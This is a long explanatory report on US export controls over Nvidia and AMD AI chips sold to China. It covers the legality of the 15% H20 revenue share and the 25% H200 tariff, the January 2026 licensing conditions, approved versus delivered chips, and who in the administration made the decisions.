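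The 15% arrangement would almost certainly fail this test. The rate was 120 times the harbor charge, and the amount depended entirely on sales. Suppose two companies apply to sell the same chip to similar customers, one for $10 million and the other for $1 billion. BIS would do much the same work on both applications, but the first company would pay $1.5 million and the second $150 million. According to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that 15% of sales revenue was about as standard as a tax gets, whatever officials called it.

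The government's best answer to the constitutional objection is that the clause protects goods exported "from any State", and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. ECRA lets the United States control foreign-made chips that contain or depend on American technology, so an H20 can need an American export license without entering the country. If Nvidia shipped H20s directly from Asia to China, a court could decide that they were not exports from a state. IBM and U.S. Shoe had shipped their goods from the United States, so neither case settles the question. This argument does not answer the objection under ECRA, whose fee ban applies to license applications wherever the goods are.

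### Was the payment voluntary?

A company may give the government money, and a true gift is neither a fee nor a tax. The administration could say that Nvidia and AMD voluntarily offered to share their revenue.

The facts fit this defense poorly. The companies could not sell the chips without licenses, and the president has said he asked for the money in return for allowing the sales. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that demanding money in exchange for a land-use permit can violate the Constitution's protection of property. That case concerned a different clause, but its reasoning would be relevant here, because an applicant's agreement to pay does not show that the government had the right to demand payment.

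Consent matters more in practice, because a company that has agreed to pay may find it hard to recover the money and is less likely to try.

### How far does the president's security power go?

The president could have blocked all H20 sales to China, so it may seem that he could also take the less drastic step of allowing them for a fee.

However, the power to refuse an export license does not automatically include the power to sell one. In ECRA, Congress let the president refuse licenses but restricted charging for them. The Export Clause has no exception for national security, and the power to tax belongs to Congress. A court would probably defer to the president on whether the H20 was dangerous, but would have much less reason to defer on whether a percentage of sales is a tax.

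The government would also have trouble combining the two defenses, because it would need to show that the payment was part of its control over the chips to rely on national security, but separate from that control to call the payment voluntary.

### Why the companies did not sue

A plaintiff normally needs "standing" to challenge a government action in federal court, which means the action must have caused them a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Taxpayers who object to how the government raises money usually lack standing, and so do individual members of Congress who think the executive has ignored a law.

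Nvidia and AMD would have had standing to sue once they paid, but little reason to do so. Keeping 85% of the revenue from a sale was better than losing the sale, and BIS can revoke a license without notice. Nvidia also hoped for permission to sell more powerful chips. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that he did not expect the companies to sue, since they had "agreed" to the deal, but he thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

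Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought there was "a very good chance" that courts would strike down the arrangement. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that had no such arrangement, Fortune reported.

No such case over the payments has come to light since, and neither has a Justice Department opinion defending them. The lawsuits that Nvidia describes in its report for the quarter to July 2026 are all shareholder cases about older sales linked to cryptocurrency. A company that paid could still sue to get its money back. The Court of Federal Claims can order the government to return money it took illegally, and claimants normally have six years to file.

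### How much was there to collect?

Nvidia received its licenses but had shipped no chips under them when it announced its results on August 27, 2025, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its licensed H20 sales had reached only about $60 million by February 2026, so the government's share would be:

$60 million × 15% = $9 million

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter in early 2025. If sales had continued at that pace, the government would have been due $690 million each quarter.

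It is unclear whether Nvidia paid the $9 million. In its annual report, Nvidia states the revenue from the August licenses but does not mention a payment alongside it. The government had published no rule, so there was no public procedure for calculating the amount or sending it to the Treasury.

AMD may have owed more. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay the 15%. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last three months of 2025. The government's share under the arrangement would have been roughly $59 million, but this calculation does not prove that AMD paid it.

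### How the 25% became an import tariff

For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead of the kind of informal arrangement it had used for the H20. Trump announced a 25% share in December 2025, and on January 14, 2026, he signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on a small group of imported chips.

The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. This law lets the president restrict imports after the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Trump that finding on December 22, two weeks after the H200 announcement. He recommended an immediate 25% tariff on what he called a very narrow category of chips, and broad semiconductor tariffs later.

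The category covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, ranges narrow enough to single out individual products.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
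| B300 | about 60,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

A separate range, from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, covers AMD's MI325X.

Most American buyers do not have to pay the tariff because it exempts chips for large US data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and government use. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

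An H200 going from Taiwan to Shenzhen would not normally pass through the United States. The export licenses make it do so by requiring an inspection there before delivery, and Nvidia says that every H200 shipped under the program therefore incurs the tariff. Importers can often recover a duty when they send the goods abroad again, through a refund called "drawback". The proclamation rules this out. For a $100 million batch of H200s, the result is:

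| Final destination | Tariff | Refund on leaving the US |
|---|---|---|
| Large data center in Texas | None | Not applicable |
| Approved customer in China | $25 million | None |

### Does the tariff solve the legal problems?

The tariff answers the main objections to the 15% share reasonably well. Its text is published, it is based on a statute, and US Customs and Border Protection can collect it. Congress can tax imports, and it gave the president a role in doing so through Section 232. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld President Gerald Ford's use of the section to charge fees on imported oil.

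The tariff also largely avoids ECRA's fee ban, because an importer owes the money when a chip enters the country, not when BIS considers an application. The tariff and the license are still linked, since the license requires the chips to enter the country, which triggers the tariff. The law firm commentary in National Law Review advises companies importing such chips for re-export to China to plan for both the duty and the export license. But the inspection could have its own security purpose, such as checking that a shipment contains only the licensed chips, which would make it harder to dismiss the inspection as a way of raising revenue.

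The Export Clause is a more serious difficulty. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said that the clause forbids duties imposed on goods because of their "exportation or intended exportation". An exporter could argue that the H200 tariff is such a duty, because the same chip is exempt if it stays in a large American data center and taxable if it continues to China. The Court rejected the government's label in *U.S. Shoe*, and it could do so again.

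Bringing the chips to the United States also weakens the government's defense that they are not exports from a state. That may have been true of H20s shipped from Taiwan to China, but an H200 that leaves an American inspection site for China is clearly an export from a state.

The government would reply that the duty is due when the chip arrives, before its export begins. *U.S. Shoe* gives this distinction some support, because the ruling ended the harbor charge for exports but not for imports. The tariff can also apply to chips that stay in the country. Under the proclamation, a site is a "U.S. data center" only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company importing H200s for a smaller site might have to pay unless another exemption applied. A court could therefore treat the measure as a genuine import tariff with many exceptions, even if few domestic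 buyers paid it.

It is also unclear whether the tariff fits Section 232. The proclamation justifies the tariff on the grounds that the country depends on foreign chips and that the tariff will encourage domestic manufacturing. That reasoning makes little sense for H200s bound for China, which American customers will never use and which enter the country because the government requires it. But courts have generally given presidents wide latitude under the section, and the finding covers chip imports as a whole, so this objection would probably fail. The government would have a good chance of defending the tariff in court, but a poor chance of defending the 15% share.

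An importer could test this by suing in the Court of International Trade, as U.S. Shoe did. Nvidia still has reason not to sue, because a lawsuit would challenge part of the program that allows its sales.

### What the licensed H200 sales would yield

Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the government received a simple share of that revenue, the two rates would give:

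15% × $2.4 billion = $360 million

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million

The actual tariff could be lower, because customs officers apply the rate to the value of the goods at import and not to Nvidia's later revenue. If the declared value equals the Chinese customer's price, the duty is $600 million. If it is closer to the cost of making the chips, the duty could be far smaller. Nvidia's gross margin of 75% across all its products implies that production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. On that basis:

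25% × ($2.4 billion × 25%) = $150 million

Nvidia's margin on the H200 may differ from its average, so this is only a rough guide to the lower end. The timing may also differ, because a revenue share is due only when Nvidia makes a sale, while the tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, even if China later turns them away.

| Sales to China | Revenue | Rate | Amount if charged on revenue |
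|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, August 2025 to February 2026 | about $60 million | 15% | about $9 million |
| AMD MI308, last quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | 15% | about $59 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, quarter to July 2026 | under $890 million | 25% | under $223 million |
| Nvidia Hopper, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

The July figures are upper limits, based on Nvidia's statement that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue. The government does not appear to have published how much the tariff raised from these chips, so the amounts in the table cannot be checked against actual receipts.

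Nvidia has paid the tariff out of its own earnings, and said in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers. The sales came to only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the October quarter. Kress said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, so the government has little more to collect for now.

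### Putting a price on a security control

Even a lawful charge could be bad policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, argued in August 2025 that the government should prohibit chip sales that endanger national security rather than make money from them. Putting a price on security concerns, he said, would show China and American allies that US principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, also warned against giving the government an incentive to grant licenses.

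Harrell made a similar point about budgets, saying that agencies might approve harmful exports "because they want the cash". The sums so far are too small to be a strong motive for the government as a whole, since even $600 million every quarter would be less than 0.05% of annual federal revenue of more than $5 trillion. The concern is greater in an individual negotiation, because a president can present the payment as a success, while any harm to national security is uncertain and may appear years later.

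The administration replied that it had not given up anything important. Trump called the H20 an old chip that China already had in a "different form". For the H200, which was harder to describe as old, the administration pointed to limits on the sales. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that the terms barred military use and capped China's purchases at half the quantity sold in the United States. Nvidia said that selling to vetted commercial customers struck "a thoughtful balance".

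This argument supports the sales more than the charge. The limits may make a sale safe, but giving the government 25% of the price does not in itself make it safer. A charge could reduce the risk by making the chips so expensive that Chinese companies bought fewer of them, but Nvidia absorbed the tariff, which suggests that this did not happen. The stronger argument for charging is that the government might as well share in the profits of a sale it has already judged acceptable.

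That argument holds only if the government judges the risk before it discusses the price. But by Trump's account of the H20 deal, he asked for the money while deciding whether to release the chip. At the same press conference, he said that Huang would return to discuss a weaker version of the Blackwell chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, concluded that export licenses appeared to be "up for sale".

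## How did the stronger H200 come to be approved for China, and what was sold?

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20. A month earlier, his administration had ruled out sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including a scaled-down version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 policy into its regulations in January 2026, with conditions on quantity, testing and customers. By May it had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Far fewer arrived, mainly because the Chinese government restricted imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 2026 and then stopped shipping.

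### The reduced Blackwell

Trump said in August 2025, at the press conference where he confirmed the 15% deal on the H20, that he might allow a version of Blackwell with 30% to 50% less performance. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, with about half the computing power of the B300.

Before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, Trump said they would discuss Blackwell. Afterward he said they had not. In a CBS interview broadcast on November 2, he said the United States would not let China have the most advanced chips. Two days later, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to China "at this time". The Information, a technology publication, then reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow sales of the B30A to China either.

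No new rule was needed, because Blackwell chips were already subject to a presumption of denial. Leavitt's wording also did not rule out a different decision later.

### The announcement of December 8

Trump wrote on social media that he had told Xi that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, and that Xi had responded positively. The deal excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the later Rubin generation. The US government would receive 25% of the sales. According to JD Supra, the policy also covered AMD's MI325X.

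The official reasons were mostly economic. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's January announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

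Neither man explained why the security risk had become acceptable. Bloomberg reported a fuller argument in December 2025, citing a person familiar with the decision. Officials had concluded that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, and they expected the company to be able to make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. That forecast now looks too high, since IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips of all kinds shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

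### How the H200 compares

| Chip | Position on sales to China | TPP | 8-bit operations per second | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licensed from August 2025 | about 2,400 | 296 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 | about 15,800 | 1,979 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B30A (reported design) | Not allowed | about 30,000 | about 2,500 trillion | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
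| B300 | Not allowed | about 60,000 | about 5,000 trillion | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing power, about 1.5 times its memory and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. It is therefore much better for training, but only slightly faster at answering a single user's question. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about a third higher than the Huawei 910C's score of roughly 12,000.

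By TPP, the B30A, the Blackwell chip that the administration refused to approve, would have been nearly twice as powerful as the H200, the Hopper chip it approved. Much of that difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the B30A would have been only about 26% faster, and it would have had less memory bandwidth. For many tasks, the H200 therefore gave Chinese companies most of what they would have gained from the B30A, though the refusal still denied them a more energy-efficient chip that could use the newer 4-bit formats.

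### The conditions of the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, but the B30A's TPP would have been too high.

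The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. H200s shipped directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial, so the chips pass through the United States, where they incur the 25% tariff. The presumption also remains for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Hangzhou than in Singapore.

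An exporter may send China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a chip that it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's preamble states this limit in number of products, while the regulation states it in total TPP. For a single model, the two give the same result because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

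American sales are counted from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States, which for the H200 was in 2024, to the date of the application. The limit keeps China's licensed supply of H200s below the American supply, but it does not restrict how fast Nvidia can ship them. Nvidia could send China in a few months half of what American customers had bought over nearly two years, at a time when many of those customers had already moved on to Blackwell. The limit also discourages companies from designing chips only for China, since a chip with no American sales could not be sold there.

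The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, so the second condition is hard to meet if Blackwell is sold out and Nvidia has to order new H200s. Sales of chips already in stock would meet it easily.

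Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory may test a sample that it selects from each batch, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The testing should catch an exporter that sends a stronger chip than the license allows, but it cannot show what happens to the chips in China.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Companies on Commerce's Entity List may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The rule does not mention the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can receive H200s unless it meets BIS's own definition of a military user.

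The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and protects its site. This matters most for cloud companies. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Cloud companies also may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with users the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, this restriction would stop it from doing the same with a model trained on licensed H200s.

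BIS can check the conditions on performance, quantity and testing from within the United States. The conditions on military use and remote access are harder to enforce because much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China. BIS says it will routinely confirm what exporters certify, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

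Even an application that meets every condition can fail, because BIS and the other reviewing departments keep their discretion to refuse it.

### What BIS approved

License applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications for China. According to the records, as of May 11, 2026, the companies had submitted 21 applications to send 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%.

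BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips. Some applications may still have been pending, and BIS may have approved others for smaller quantities. The limit of half the American volume could also explain part of the gap. If all the requested chips had been H200s, Nvidia would have needed to ship about 6.9 million in the United States to stay within that limit, compared with about 1.76 million for the approved quantity.

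The approvals were large by Chinese standards. If every approved chip were an H200, their combined processing power would be:

879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

That is about as much as Huawei would ship in a year at its pace in early 2026, assuming all its chips were as powerful as the 910C. The real total depends on the mix of chips in the licenses.

According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent and Alibaba alone account for just over a quarter of the 879,868 approved chips.

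Some of the buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, Inquisitr reports, citing Bloomberg Law. The Pentagon had already listed Tencent in January 2025. Tencent and Alibaba both deny being military companies. A listing mainly restricts business with the Pentagon and does not ban exports, so BIS broke no rule simply by licensing a listed company. Still, the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to companies that the Pentagon has publicly linked to China's military.

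The House Foreign Affairs Committee's statement *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. It does not name the companies or claim that BIS approved their involvement.

### From approval to delivery

Before BIS published its rule, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let the chip in.

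The blockage lasted for months. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips. Exports were still minimal in July.

That month The Information reported that Beijing was loosening its restrictions slightly. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. This split makes sense for a government trying to support its own chipmakers. The H200's advantage over Chinese chips is largest in training, where Nvidia's software also matters most, while Huawei and its competitors can already serve the large market for inference.

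ByteDance and Tencent then received some of the first H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia has not published the number of chips, but Reuters had reported in December 2025 that it was charging Chinese customers about $27,000 for each H200. At that price:

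$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

A source told Reuters in November that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If all 10 approved companies had received that many, the total would have been about 100,000, which fits the revenue fairly well.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested by May 11, 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| Approved by BIS by the same date | 879,868 |
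| Total that Beijing might allow, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 (estimate from revenue) |

Even with the small sales of the previous quarter, then, Chinese companies had probably bought less than a sixth of what BIS had approved.

Chinese companies were willing to spend far more on American hardware than the H200 figures suggest, so weak demand does not explain the difference. At the end of October, sellers on the unofficial Chinese market were offering servers with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. That is roughly $115,000 for each chip and its share of the server, about four times Nvidia's reported price for the chip alone. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent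 had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### The chips in Hong Kong

The same Reuters story reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The number comes from two unnamed people. Nvidia and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

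Nvidia's accounts show that most of the 600,000 chips cannot have been completed sales under the licenses at $27,000 each. At that price, they would be worth about $16 billion, while the company's licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October came to less than $3.3 billion. Nvidia may still have owned them, some may have come from other sellers, or the sources may have overestimated the number. But 600,000 is below the quantity that BIS had approved, so the report is compatible with the license records.

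Tom's Hardware reported that most of the licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them. The difference between US and Chinese controls could explain why. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so licensed chips have reached their authorized destination once they arrive in the city. But Beijing runs a separate customs border between Hong Kong and the mainland, where it can stop the chips.

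A stockpile of this size would also create a security risk. The licenses cover particular users, and BIS would normally refuse to let them transfer the chips to anyone else in China. But unofficial buyers were paying several times the normal price, and three of Reuters' sources said small quantities of chips had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. The pre-export tests in the United States could not prevent such transfers, so prevention would depend on the companies holding the chips and on what BIS could find out in Hong Kong.

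### Why did Nvidia stop shipping?

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on an earnings call on November 17, 2026. She did not give a reason or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne. The sales made up so little of Nvidia's revenue that giving them up would not affect its results much.

Beijing's restrictions are one likely cause of the halt, because sending more chips made little sense if hundreds of thousands were already waiting at the border. Politics in Washington may also have contributed. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were bringing major changes to the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia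 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark is too general to show that security concerns caused the halt.

Nvidia had stopped selling the product, although the US government had not announced a ban and was still prepared to license sales case by case under the January rule.

### Renting newer chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent American chips, including the Blackwells they could not buy, over the internet from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The chips never entered China, so the controls on shipments did not necessarily apply. This made refusing to sell Blackwells to China less effective, because a company in Shenzhen can train a model on a rented chip in Malaysia much as it would on its own.

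The BIS rule of November 2026 addresses this by requiring a license for chips going to data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. In terms of Blackwell chips, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, or 216 chips, would therefore exceed it. Training a leading model takes far more chips than that, so the rule should cover any Chinese developer that rents enough Blackwells in one place to train one. It would be less effective against a developer that hid its identity or spread its work among many unconnected providers.

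Megaspeed shows why officials were worried. The company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Renting out chips this way was often legal, but sending them on to China without a license would not be. The Commerce and Justice departments are investigating Megaspeed, and Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia. Megaspeed said in 2025 that it complied with the law, including US export controls.

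The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau made it harder for chip designers in higher-risk countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

After the rules of January and November 2026, a Chinese company's options were as follows:

| Way to obtain computing power | US licensing policy |
|---|---|
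| H200s exported from the United States to China | Case-by-case review |
| H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to China | Presumption of denial |
| H200s for the company's own data center outside China | Presumption of denial |
| B300s shipped to China | Presumption of denial |
| Large-scale rental from a foreign data center | Case-by-case review of the supplier's application |

The policy still restricts renting Blackwells somewhat less than buying them. One argument for this is that a foreign data center can cut off a customer, while the United States cannot easily recover a chip from China. But a developer can download a trained model's weights and keep them even if it later loses access to the chips.

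Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the November rule, said no further limits were needed. Tang reported that many lawmakers want stricter laws, including tracking of exported chips and a role for Congress in reviewing licenses for China. The effect of the existing limits will depend partly on how often BIS approves applications from foreign data centers. If it refuses most of them, Chinese developers will have more reason to press their own government to release the H200s.

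## Who made the decisions?

Trump has said that he personally negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's H20 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that Trump did the same for the H200. Trump also made the final decision to sell the H200 to China, after several weeks of discussion with his advisers. The evidence on the other decisions is weaker. Unnamed sources describe David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as a central figure in the talks with the UAE. It is unclear who first proposed dropping the diffusion rule or banning the H20. Officials who opposed chip sales lost most of these arguments, but in October 2025 they reportedly persuaded Trump not to offer China Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

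In the table, "on the record" means that a named participant described the decision publicly or under oath.

| Decision | Who asked for it | Who reportedly objected | Who settled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Chip and cloud companies and foreign governments, with Sacks's support | No named official | Commerce announced it, and Trump's part is unclear | Firm on the announcement, weak on who decided |
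| UAE agreement, May 2025 | The UAE, with support from Sacks and Steve Witkoff | National Security Council staff, including David Feith | Trump, with the UAE's president | Firm on Trump's approval, unnamed sources on his advisers' roles |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Officials whose names are not public | Huang | Commerce, citing a directive from Trump | Firm on Commerce's action, weak on who proposed it |
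| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Huang, with Sacks's support | Former officials, after the announcement | Trump | On the record about the reasons, unnamed sources on the key meeting |
| Revenue share, August 2025 | Trump | No named official beforehand | Trump and Huang | On the record from Trump |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | Huang, with Sacks's support | Unnamed "national security hawks" | Trump | On the record about who decided, one unnamed source on the options |

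### The diffusion rule

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), carried out this decision by telling his enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Two more senior officials had reasons to want the rule gone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary and Kessler's superior, said in March 2025 that he hoped to include export controls in trade negotiations, which is easier when countries don't know what to expect from a published cap. Sacks criticized the rule at an investment forum in Riyadh on May 13, the day BIS posted its announcement, saying it had restricted the spread of American technology around the world.

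Neither statement shows who made the decision or when Trump approved it. There may have been little argument about it, since the rule was a Biden policy that no company yet had to follow, and both the chip industry and friendly governments disliked it.

### The talks with the UAE

Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, asked for easier access to AI chips when he visited Washington in March 2025. Sacks met him in May and argued publicly for a partnership.

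According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, some National Security Council staff wanted tighter limits to keep American technology from reaching China. After Trump dismissed David Feith, one of those staff members, Sacks took a central role in the negotiations.

Middle East Eye, citing the Times, reports that Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy to the Middle East, argued for selling the UAE advanced chips. Members of Congress then asked the State Department's internal watchdog to investigate, writing that Witkoff and Sacks had both "played key roles" in relaxing the restrictions. Their letter is not strong independent evidence, because they wrote it after reading the Times report. The Times also reported that Witkoff met Sheikh Tahnoon off the coast of Sardinia in the summer, after Trump had announced the agreement. That meeting could have affected the licenses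 the UAE was still waiting for, but not the terms agreed in May.

The White House said Sacks had acted appropriately and had no financial interest in the deal. Sacks rejected as inaccurate a later Times article about his investments and his work on chip exports, according to Particle.news' *Sacks, White House Tech Adviser, Denies NYT Conflict Claims*. That article also mentioned White House officials who had warned that large sales to the UAE could pose security risks.

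Trump publicly approved the agreement when he presented it with the UAE's president, but Lutnick's Commerce Department still had a good deal of control over the pace of the deal. Commerce took about five months to issue the first licenses, reportedly while pressing for Emirati investment. The State Department also hinted that it still had concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, according to Just Security.

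### The National Security Council dismissals

On April 3, 2025, six weeks before the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, Trump confirmed that he had fired "some" NSC officials (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025). The day before, the far-right activist Laura Loomer had met him in the Oval Office and questioned the loyalty of staff members. Trump played down her influence, and her exact role is uncertain. KSL's *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge* reports that two people told Reuters some of the dismissals came before the meeting. Several others said she had given Trump a list of names.

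Feith's dismissal was the important one for chip exports. He was the senior director for technology and national security, and the Financial Times' *Donald Trump fires national security officials after activist alleges 'disloyalty'* describes him as a China hawk who would have played a key role in pushing security measures against Beijing. Trump also dismissed Brian Walsh, who oversaw intelligence matters, and Thomas Boodry, who handled relations with Congress. Press accounts identify only Feith, among these three, as an opponent of looser chip limits. The Times counted six dismissals in all.

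There is little evidence that Trump dismissed Feith because of his views on chips. Reuters' sources gave other reasons for the dismissals (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025). Several of the dismissed officials heard that their background checks had problems. One source mentioned concerns about leaks, and two thought the purge was aimed at people whose foreign policy views were too interventionist for Trump's allies. The NSC declined to comment.

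Commerce still tightened controls on China after the dismissals, imposing the H20 license requirement on April 9, six days after Trump confirmed them. The dismissals probably mattered more in the UAE talks, because Feith, a senior official who wanted tighter limits, left while the terms were still being negotiated.

Other people took over parts of the National Security Council's coordinating work. On May 1, Trump replaced his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, with Marco Rubio, who served on an acting basis while remaining secretary of state. Later that month, the administration sharply cut the council's staff and shifted more responsibility to the departments. David Sacks became the most prominent White House official on AI chips.

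Feith and Sacks both had strong opinions, so neither was a neutral coordinator. The change still mattered because the NSC staff normally passed the departments' objections to the president, while Sacks was a part-time adviser who had publicly committed himself to expanding exports. With a smaller NSC staff, a department that opposed a sale depended more on its own secretary to raise the objection with Trump.

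### The H20 ban and its reversal

Huang tried to prevent the H20 ban and failed. NPR reported on April 9 that the administration had paused the plan after he had dinner at Trump's Florida club (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). Nvidia received notice of the license requirement the same day. Either the pause was very short, or NPR's sources did not know that Commerce was going ahead.

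The Commerce Department's statement that it was acting on the president's directive is the best public evidence of who decided to restrict the chip sales. It is not conclusive, because the president may have given only a general instruction to protect national security, not an order to stop sales of a particular chip. The officials who drew up the restrictions have not publicly identified themselves.

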